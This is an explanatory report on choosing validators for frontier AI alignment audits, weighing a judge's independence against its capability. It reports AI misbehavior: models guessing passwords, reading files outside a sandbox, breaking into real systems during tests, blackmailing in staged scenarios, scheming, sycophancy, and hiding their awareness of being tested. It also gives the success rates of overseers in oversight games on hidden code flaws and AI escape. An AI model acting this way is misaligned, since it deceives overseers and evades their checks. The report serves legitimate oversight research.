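# Independence versus capability when choosing a validator for a frontier AI model

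## Why independence and capability can conflict in a validator

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer tests whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend and does not deceive them or work around the limits they set. These tests produce far more text than people can read, so other AI models, called validators, now do much of the probing and scoring. A weak validator may overlook faults in a stronger model, but a strong one often comes from the same developer and may share the tested model's faults.

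Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to make this choice in 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was stronger than any model then publicly released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model set up a situation and played the other parts, such as the user, and a judge model scored Mythos 5.1's behavior on several dozen scales. The previous model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, was the judge and shared the investigator role with a variant of itself that lacked the usual refusals. The company also gave Mythos 5 access to much of its internal chat and asked it to look for omissions in a near-final draft of the alignment findings. Its review was favorable, with a few reservations about omissions. Staff read hundreds of transcripts themselves, out of tens of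 thousands.

The *target model* is the new model being validated. The *validator* gives the verdict on it, and can be a model or a team of people working with models. A model's *lineage* consists of its developer, its base model, its training data, and any models whose outputs went into that data. The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached by a given date.

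A validator can make two kinds of error: it can pass a model, or a single output, that has a real flaw (a *miss*), or it can report a flaw where there is none (a *false alarm*). Some automatic fact-checkers raise false alarms by design. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a checker that compares answers strictly with a reference text will flag a correct statement if the reference omits it. A false alarm wastes time and may delay a release, while a miss can put a flawed model into use.

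Counting either kind of error takes *ground-truth labels*, verdicts known to be correct, which are usually expensive because experts have to review the cases by hand. Even with labels, the overall agreement rate can be misleading. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of AI predictions in high-stakes settings, checked an AI judge against the authors' own labels. The judge matched the labels on 102 of 105 answers (97%) when assessing whether frontier models' answers were faithful in their descriptions. But it had passed all 105 answers, including the only three that were inaccurate.

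### Why alignment is harder to check than a sum

Anyone with a calculator can check a model's addition, and a cheap calculator works as well as an expensive one. Validators have no similar answer key for alignment. They have to judge what the model would do in a vast range of situations, most of which nobody has tested, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a given act was a fault.

Some faults are also too rare to show up reliably in an audit. If a model does something harmful in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has about a two-in-three chance of containing no instance of it (0.9999^4,100 ≈ 0.66). In that case, even a perfect judge would miss the fault. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterize the rarest behaviors, and calls this an inherent limit of behavioral testing.

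The target may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Models increasingly notice signs of a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did. Models can also have this suspicion without voicing it, so Anthropic looks for it with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by the blogger cheema (2026), quotes the finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, these readouts suggested that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

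Those percentages are uncertain because they come from an AI judge reading another tool's output, again with no answer key to check against. They also don't show how the awareness affects the model's behavior, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of that effect. The awareness does not always seem to make a model look better. In some of the cases Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.1, the model apparently took the scenario for a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

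Human judges have trouble even when an answer key exists. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them research the questions online. The participants grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### The candidates

Four kinds of model could have judged Mythos 5.1, or could judge any new model like it. In the table, *open-weight* means anyone can download and run the model.

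| Candidate | Capability | Lineage | Good for | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from the same developer | A little below the target | Same | Large audits on internal material | It may have the target's flaws |
| Second model of the same strength from the same developer (*related peer*) | Equal | Same | Following the target's hardest work | The same flaws, and perhaps leniency toward a relative |
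| A rival's frontier model (*rival peer*) | About equal | Different | A strong check from other data and methods | The rival's commercial stake, and limited access |
| Older or open-weight model from elsewhere (*outsider*) | Below the target | Different | Checks that anyone can run and repeat | Flaws it is too weak to recognize |

There is some evidence for the worry about an earlier model. Part of Mythos 5.1's training accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords when it reached a login screen without credentials. When Anthropic tested for the habit on fresh tasks, every production Claude model, apparently including the judge, looked for credentials in 100% of them. This doesn't prove that the judge would overlook the habit in another model, since it might still mark that model down for guessing passwords. However, staff reading transcripts by hand were the first to notice the problem.

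In a second incident, an outside partner found that the new model had, in one of thousands of trials, used a compiler to read files outside its *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic says that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents, and that its own evaluations did not. This incident doesn't show that a related judge missed a fault common to its model family, because the hole was in the partner's sandbox and Anthropic's audit never put the behavior in front of the judge. The partner contributed a different test, which is useful but isn't the same as a different judge.

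Developers have fewer distinct models of similar capability than their product lists suggest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards, so neither could serve as a separate check on the other. But a developer may have a stronger internal model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic already had a more advanced one when it released this pair. Such a model could be more capable than the target, as few models from outside the developer could, but someone would first have to establish that it was aligned.

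Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 scored bad transcripts slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had written them. Mythos 5, the judge in this case, showed no clear bias of this kind. But if Anthropic kept to its practice of using the last model to judge the next one, Mythos 5.1 would judge its successor.

One good precedent for using a rival as validator comes from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day. Anthropic used a Claude model to conduct the conversations and Claude Opus 4 to score them. Each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters to make the tests possible. But the Anthropic team worked through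 OpenAI's public developer interface and could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. The OpenAI models had also been on sale for some time. To get an assessment before release, a developer would have to give its unreleased model to a competitor.

Older and open models are the easiest to obtain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the broad misbehavior that narrow training can cause, uses two judges, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, both far behind the frontier by the time it appeared. Because Llama is open, the researchers could compute its score from its full range of probabilities for the next word, whereas OpenAI's service returned only the likeliest few. The drawback is limited capability, which shows most in very small models. In tests for *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, more structured instructions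 shifted one 8-billion-parameter judge's errors toward misses.

### Three things called independence

People who ask for an independent validator may have any of three properties in mind.

One sense of independence is that the validator makes different mistakes from the target. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) defines the similarity of two models as how far their errors overlap beyond chance. Two models that each get half the questions right may fail on entirely different halves. Different errors are what matter for a second opinion, since a validator that goes wrong exactly where the target does adds nothing by agreeing with it.

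A validator can also be independent in the sense that it shares no training history with the target through which a flaw could pass. Company names are at best a rough guide to this, because developers can train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's efforts to stop others from distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's training mix for Mythos 5.1 included text generated by other models. So a validator from a different company may have been trained partly on the target's outputs, or both may have been trained on a third model's outputs.

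The last kind of independence is having no stake in the verdict. This applies more to whoever runs the check and decides what to publish than to the model that does the scoring. A developer wants to release its product, and a rival might profit from finding fault with it. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5.2 before release, has no competing product to sell.

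A validator can have one kind of independence without the others. An outside auditor with no stake in the result might use the target's own predecessor as its judge, which would fully share the target's training history. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic was evaluating a separately developed model but had a commercial reason to find fault. Bowman and colleagues still rated OpenAI's o3 as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. (Their judge rarely saw which model had produced a conversation, which helps limit bias.) Shared lineage doesn't always bias verdicts either. The Llama judge in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* belonged to the same family as several models whose answers it scored, and the researchers found no clear sign that this inflated its agreement with human labels, though they tested only one judge on one benchmark. Models developed separately can also make the same mistakes,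 as Goel and colleagues found when they compared models from several companies.

The usual advice is to pick a judge from another model family, at least when comparing vendors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which covers testing models for particular applications, repeats that advice but discloses that its own chatbot test used a judge from the same family as one of the contestants. The advice addresses shared training history, but one still has to measure whether the judge makes different mistakes from the models it evaluates.

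### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a conflict between independence and capability runs as follows.

1. Only a few developers are at the frontier at any one time.
2. A validator of separate lineage is therefore usually less capable than the target.
3. A less capable judge misses more.
4. So a developer that wants an independent validator pays for it in capability.

One can test premises 1 and 2 by listing the developers and evaluators who could validate the model and asking which of them would. The answer changes over time, because a rival that is a peer one month may fall behind the next.

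Testing Premise 3 would require an experiment that counts how many flaws validators of different strength miss in the same cases. Anthropic provides some evidence for it. The company had vetted its computer-use training tasks with older, weaker models, which missed some of the cheats that later models found, and a deeper audit then flagged about half of those tasks. However, a capable validator will still miss flaws if it applies the wrong criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged very differently when given the same loosely worded instruction, and more similarly when the wording was tighter.

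The drawback in premise 3 may also be reducible. Weak-to-strong oversight is research on supervising a model that is stronger than its supervisor. Recchia and colleagues describe the usual setup as one in which a trusted but weaker judge tries to evaluate, and get useful work from, a powerful but untrusted model.

The conclusion in 4 depends on an unstated assumption that a validator with a separate lineage will make different mistakes from the target, which is what the developer wants. Comparing the two models' errors case by case tests this assumption, and so does checking whether judges favor related models. If separately built models fail on the same cases, choosing a weaker outsider sacrifices capability for little benefit. The developer may not have to make that sacrifice if a related model's errors differ enough from the target's. To weigh a weaker outsider against a related peer,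 the developer needs to know both how many more errors a validator misses because of a capability gap and how many more it misses because of a shared lineage.

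## Which developers and evaluators could serve as validators

In December 2026, three developers have public models at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from Chinese labs and trail by some months. The leading group may be growing. thezvi noted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that new releases from Google and Meta could make both companies more competitive, though it was too early to assess them. If Anthropic wanted a peer to check a new Claude model, it could therefore ask OpenAI, Google or perhaps Meta. Any other validator would have to use a weaker model or get access to a frontier developer's.

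### How far apart the developers are

The capability gap between two models can be measured in index points or in months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score, so the gap in points is the difference between the two models' scores. The gap in months is the time between one developer reaching a score and another matching it. A developer can use points to see how much weaker a validator is today, and months to estimate how long it would have to wait for an equal one.

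Converting a rival's lag in months into a capability gap requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a rival four months behind has the same capability gap as a rival eight months behind had before. Across METR's full range, a four-month lag is equivalent to a lag of about five to twelve months at the earlier pace.

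In a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyberdefense, and released them generally in June. He said that by waiting, Anthropic probably sacrificed a large part of "a several-month model lead". This is weak evidence of the company's lead, because Amodei gave no measurement and was listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, which gave him a reason to make the lead sound large.

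These comparisons also leave out models that the public can't use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. As one sign of this, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A gap between public models can therefore understate how far an outsider would fall short of the model that needs checking.

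The part of the gap due to internal models seems to vary a lot. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, an internal model only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Four months later, Mills's sources described a much larger difference. According to thezvi, including recent internal models also raises an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

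If OpenAI has an internal model as strong as Anthropic's next release, there is an independent peer that doesn't appear in public rankings. But OpenAI would have to use that model on a competitor's behalf while still unsure of it. Mills's sources said that such models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

### When an independent validator has to be weaker

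When the leading developer first uses a new model that sets the frontier, any independent validator is weaker by definition, because no other company has a model as capable. The company in second place can rent a stronger model from the leader, if the leader will sell it access, and a company in tenth place has many stronger models to choose from.

The leading developer can also wait for a rival to catch up. Suppose the nearest rival was four months behind when Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. The rival could have supplied an equally capable model by June, just in time for a check before general release. If the lag was six months, Anthropic would have had to delay the release until August. By then it had Model 2, and the rival would again have been behind.

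Waiting also doesn't address the risk from internal use, which starts earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July, claims that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside customers' use than from the company's own use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers. On that view, a check in June would have come after four months of the more dangerous kind of use. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

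A validator may not need to equal the model it checks in every ability, though. Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, so an overall score can hide the strengths a validator needs. The gap that matters is in the abilities the check requires. Noticing that a model lied to its user about a failed test may take much less skill than the programming the model was doing at the time, but following subtle sabotage in the same code may take just as much. Experiments are needed to measure how many more problems a validator misses because of a given gap. Still, a rival that is two months behind deserves consideration before a developer rejects it as too weak.

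### Establishing where a model comes from

Company names are only a rough guide to a model's lineage. Establishing it requires knowing which base model the developer started from, which models wrote the synthetic text in its training data, and which models graded its answers during training. The base model is sometimes listed in release documents. Finding out the other two usually requires the developer's cooperation, even when the weights are open, because weights don't come with a list of what the model learned from.

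Distillation is the main reason to ask whether two developers' models are independent. A developer can distill a stronger model through ordinary paid accounts by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. The developer's model then learns the stronger model's mistakes along with its correct answers, and possibly other traits. The stronger model's owner may not know this has happened, and the developer may not want to disclose it.

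Most public evidence on how often developers distill each other's models consists of statements from companies that object to the practice. Amodei wrote that distillation is generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, but that the company spends significant energy and resources on stopping it because of its implications for national security and safety. He mentioned this alongside Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. This suggests that distillation happens often enough to be worth fighting, but not what share of models are trained with it or how much of any model's training it accounts for.

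A developer gains more from distilling a stronger model than a weaker one, so weaker models are more likely to have been trained on stronger models' outputs. If so, a lagging open-weight model, which looks like the obvious independent choice, may have been trained on more output from the target's model family than a direct rival's model was. This is an inference from incentives, not a finding about any particular model, but it is a good reason to treat an outside model's separate lineage as unproven until its developer has documented the training data.

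Models from separate lineages can come to resemble each other without anyone intending it. Developers collect text from the same public web, which now contains a great deal of writing by Claude and ChatGPT. They also use similar training methods. Mills describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, as a primary training method that teaches capable models to game their rewards. Two companies that never exchanged data could both end up with models that cheat on tests, simply because both rewarded passing them.

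### What happened when two rivals tested each other

The 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI is a useful example because it had a rival developer test real models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Its main auditing agent was a variant of Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The agent started from 250 short written scenarios, invented the details and conversed with the target model. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

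Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company egregiously misaligned. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and usually complied when simply asked directly. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a staged scenario that gave models a motive for blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

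OpenAI ran its own tests on the two Claude models. They were the best of the group at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming, and Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least often.

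OpenAI had developed almost all of the scheming scenarios by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. If the weaknesses had been specific to OpenAI's training, the Claude models should have done clearly better, but OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. With only 13 artificial scenarios, this isn't strong evidence, but together with the sycophancy that both companies' models showed, it suggests that separate developers can produce models with similar faults.

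However, a validator that has a fault can sometimes detect it in other models. Opus 4 was one of the two models most prone to encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional, and it was also the judge whose scores Anthropic published for that behavior. Anthropic had no ground-truth labels for these conversations, so nobody knows how many cases Opus 4 missed.

OpenAI said the results on o3 matched its internal findings, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally lined up with its existing research priorities. It particularly valued the tests it would not have thought to run, such as those for whistleblowing and odd spiritual talk. Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models and how to improve its tests. On this evidence, a rival's main contribution is a different set of questions, and a developer could get some of that benefit without the rival's model.

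The exercise covered only models that were already public, and it had several other limits. It did not include GPT-5, which was not yet available. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. OpenAI could read the private reasoning of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could not read that of OpenAI's. OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than its own model's. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote that outright in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 seemed to avoid such language even when it deceived.

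Unfamiliarity caused other problems. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in a text-only setup it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. The Claude models were much more successful in a separate test of covert sabotage, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its setup, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's automatic graders also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak scenario the Claude models looked worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for those mistakes.

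The most important limit is that Anthropic published no scores from its main audit for deception and self-preservation, the faults that people most want an alignment check to find. It left them out because the auditing agent often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly and the judge often lost track of what the target's actions had led to. Even a judge from a leading developer, roughly a peer of the models it was scoring, was not good enough to measure these faults.

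### Obstacles to a rival's check before release

Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected closely coordinated exercises like this to be a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organizing and require expertise in unfamiliar models. Doing one early enough to affect the release decision is even harder.

Secrecy is the most obvious difficulty. Even limited access to an unreleased model helps a competitor, because the outputs it collects as a validator can also be used for distillation. The model's developer could instead ask for the competitor's tests and run them itself. Anthropic has published some of its materials for this purpose, including SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model tries to do something harmful without a monitoring model noticing. The competitor then gets no access to the new model, but the developer being checked controls the run and chooses what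 to report.

Anthropic could pay to use a rival's public model as the judge. If a GPT model scored Claude transcripts, the judge would come from a different lineage, and no OpenAI staff would need to take part. The transcripts would still pass through OpenAI's servers, so Anthropic would need a contract governing what OpenAI could do with them. Anthropic would also be limited to OpenAI's public model, which is not its best one.

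A competitor has a commercial reason to find fault with the target model, but it may also have a reason to go easy on it if it expects the same treatment when its own model is evaluated. In 2025 the two companies showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings, and neither report was especially harsh. Readers can't tell from the reports alone whether that reflects honesty or courtesy. Having a third party rescore a sample of the transcripts would help.

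Testing by a rival may delay a release less than the 2025 exercise suggests. Those tests ran through June and early July, and the reports came out on August 27. A delay of two or three months would use up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models for about four months before general release while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks, and a rival could have tested them during that period with little or no added delay. Common testing software would also shorten the work. After the exercise, OpenAI recommended more standardization and said that independent evaluators such as the US and UK government institutes were well placed to provide it.

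### Outside evaluators and borrowed models

An organization that doesn't build frontier models, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, can still use them in validation. It can use one model to invent test scenarios and another to score the transcripts, then have its own staff decide what the scores mean. This gives a neutral organization access to capability that it could never afford to create.

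An evaluator's trade-offs depend on whose models it borrows. An older Claude would share a lineage with the new Claude it was validating, even if the evaluator were neutral. A rival's model avoids that problem, but the evaluator would have to send confidential transcripts to the rival or negotiate a private installation. An open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own machines, where nobody else can see the transcripts or withdraw the model, but it will be months behind the frontier.

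An ordinary public model, unlike the variant that Anthropic used in 2025, may also decline to play a user who wants help with a bomb. An evaluator limited to public models lags behind any developer that has stronger ones internally. The developer could close that gap by lending the evaluator one of its internal models, but the validator would then again share a lineage with the model it checks.

How much access a validator gets matters at least as much as which validator is chosen. For a March review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. Around the same time, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In June,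 METR said that deeper access had allowed it to put a bound on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. Using one evaluator for four developers makes comparison easier, but a blind spot in METR's methods would affect all four assessments.

METR had much less information for its October review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. They based this mainly on those models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it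 existed.

That verdict goes out of date quickly. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable successor needs a new argument, and by November Mills's sources were describing much more powerful models. The October review also shows how much a little access can change a reviewer's assessment. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

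Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The data seem to have changed METR's expectations. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

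Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. In November, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The two pieces of work covered different risks, so the comparison isn't clean, but it points to a trade-off in which an evaluator who sees more secrets may be able to show less of its reasoning.

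Giving an outside evaluator access can help even before the evaluator has judged anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Claude was again reviewing Claude's transcripts, but the fourth incident had been missed because its transcripts were left out of the search, so a model from any other family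 would have missed it too.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. SE Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

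METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and it disagreed with Anthropic again in the November review. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either review. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a model has plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but Anthropic decides whether to keep using the model.

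## What a capability gap costs the validator

When a validator is weaker than the target model, the developer has to collect more ground-truth labels to learn how often the target goes wrong, and the validator misses more of the target's flaws. Researchers have proved a limit on how many labels a weak judge can save, and have measured the extra misses in a range of mostly small experiments.

### How many labels a weaker judge can save

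Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are acceptable. Experts could label a random sample, which is accurate but slow, or another model could judge every answer, which is cheap but may be biased. The developer can also combine the two, by having the judge score many answers and using the experts' small sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save.

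In their setup, which covers safety tests as well as exams, every answer has a true score of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The target's overall score is the share of its answers that earn a 1. The judge also scores each answer 1 or 0, and its *agreement rate* is the share of its scores that match the true ones. The *sample efficiency factor* measures how much the judge's verdicts add to the expert labels. If the factor is 1.5, 1,000 expert labels plus the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate of the target's overall score as 1,500 expert labels alone.

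The factor depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variation in true scores that the judge's scores account for. With unlimited verdicts, the developer knows the judge's average exactly, but the correction to that average still rests on the experts' sample. The judge's scores say nothing about the remaining share of the variation, 1 − ρ², so the labels have to cover it. The variance of the best estimate is therefore 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the judge, which gives

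sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues proved that if experts label a random sample, no unbiased method can use a judge's scores to make each expert label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels. If ρ² is 0.3, each label is worth at most 1.43 labels, however many answers the judge scores.

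Their main result is that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 but no higher than the target's score, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. A developer with 1,000 expert labels and unlimited verdicts from this judge has the equivalent of at most 2,000 expert labels.

To see why, suppose the target gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's agreement rate is also 90%, so the judge is wrong about 100 answers. If it catches all 100 bad answers, its 100 errors must all be false alarms, and half of the 200 answers it flags are fine. If it catches only 60, then 40 of its errors are misses and 60 are false alarms, so half of its flags are still wrong. A judge that errs at least as often as the target fails will raise at least one false alarm for every failure it catches. Flags that are right no more than half the time can't account for more than half of the variation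 in true scores. Here ρ² is about 0.44 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, which makes the 1,000 labels worth about 1,800 and 1,320 respectively.

The limit holds however high the agreement rate is. A judge that passes everything can match 97% of the labels, as one did in an example earlier in this report, but it saves no labels because its verdict is the same whether the true label is pass or fail.

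A more accurate judge raises the cap. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the target, where ε is at most 1, the cap becomes 2/ε. Each label could then be worth up to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes, and up to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

This condition is harder to meet in alignment work than on an exam, because a well-behaved target rarely fails. If the target misbehaves in one session out of 200, a judge that misreads one session out of 100 makes twice as many mistakes as the target, and the factor-of-two cap applies. This holds whether the judge is a related peer, a rival peer or a weaker outsider. Closing the capability gap can raise ρ, but the cap still applies unless the judge errs less often than the target misbehaves.

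Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by marking models against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. The factor was below two in every pairing except when the flagship models of the time judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. It was often well below two, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4's factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor was still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and slightly above two for Llama-3-70B.

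Dorner and colleagues say that sampling more cleverly than at random might partly get around the limit, though in their tests it rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a judge. Larger gains are possible if judging is substantially easier than the task, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialized judge.

The limit also applies to estimating a rate, which is only part of a validator's job. In the first case above, experts would find all 100 bad answers by reading only the 200 flagged ones, a fifth of the total. But to check whether the judge had missed any, they would also have to sample the 800 answers it passed.

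### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Developers often want to know whether a new model behaves better than the last one, and a weak judge can rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions, and two models are also right on all 80. Of the other 20 questions, the first model gets 5 right and the second gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On the questions the judge gets wrong, a model agrees with it only when the model is also wrong. The first model therefore agrees with the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions and the second on 80 + 5 = 85, so the judge scores the worse model ten points higher.

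A full reversal of the ranking requires the better models to answer correctly every question the judge answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that this is mostly true of real classifiers. They also had Llama-3-70B grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard on MMLU, where questions have more than two possible answers and Llama-3-70B is 79% accurate. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

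In the worst case, a judge with agreement rate r can be trusted to rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Judges on MT-Bench agreed with experts about 85% of the time, so the scores would have to differ by more than about 30 points. The best models usually differ by a few points, so guaranteeing the correct ranking would require an agreement rate above 99%.

The same thing could happen in an alignment check. If a new model refuses a request because it detects a danger that the judge misses, the judge may mark the refusal as a fault and score the older model, which complied, higher.

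### When the target works against the check

A misaligned target might also try to get its faults past the validator. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each, on the Elo scale used in chess. The ratings predict the result:

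chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then asked how these ratings depend on general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. They proposed a curve with three phases. The rating is flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line with ability, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. Results from a simple counting game, in which models wrote programs that played each other, roughly fit this curve.

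The slope of the middle phase is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. If the overseer's slope is steeper than its opponent's, a fixed capability gap becomes less dangerous as both models improve. If the opponent's slope is steeper, the same gap becomes more dangerous. The four oversight games had quite different slopes:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
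|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI's escape in a simulated story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

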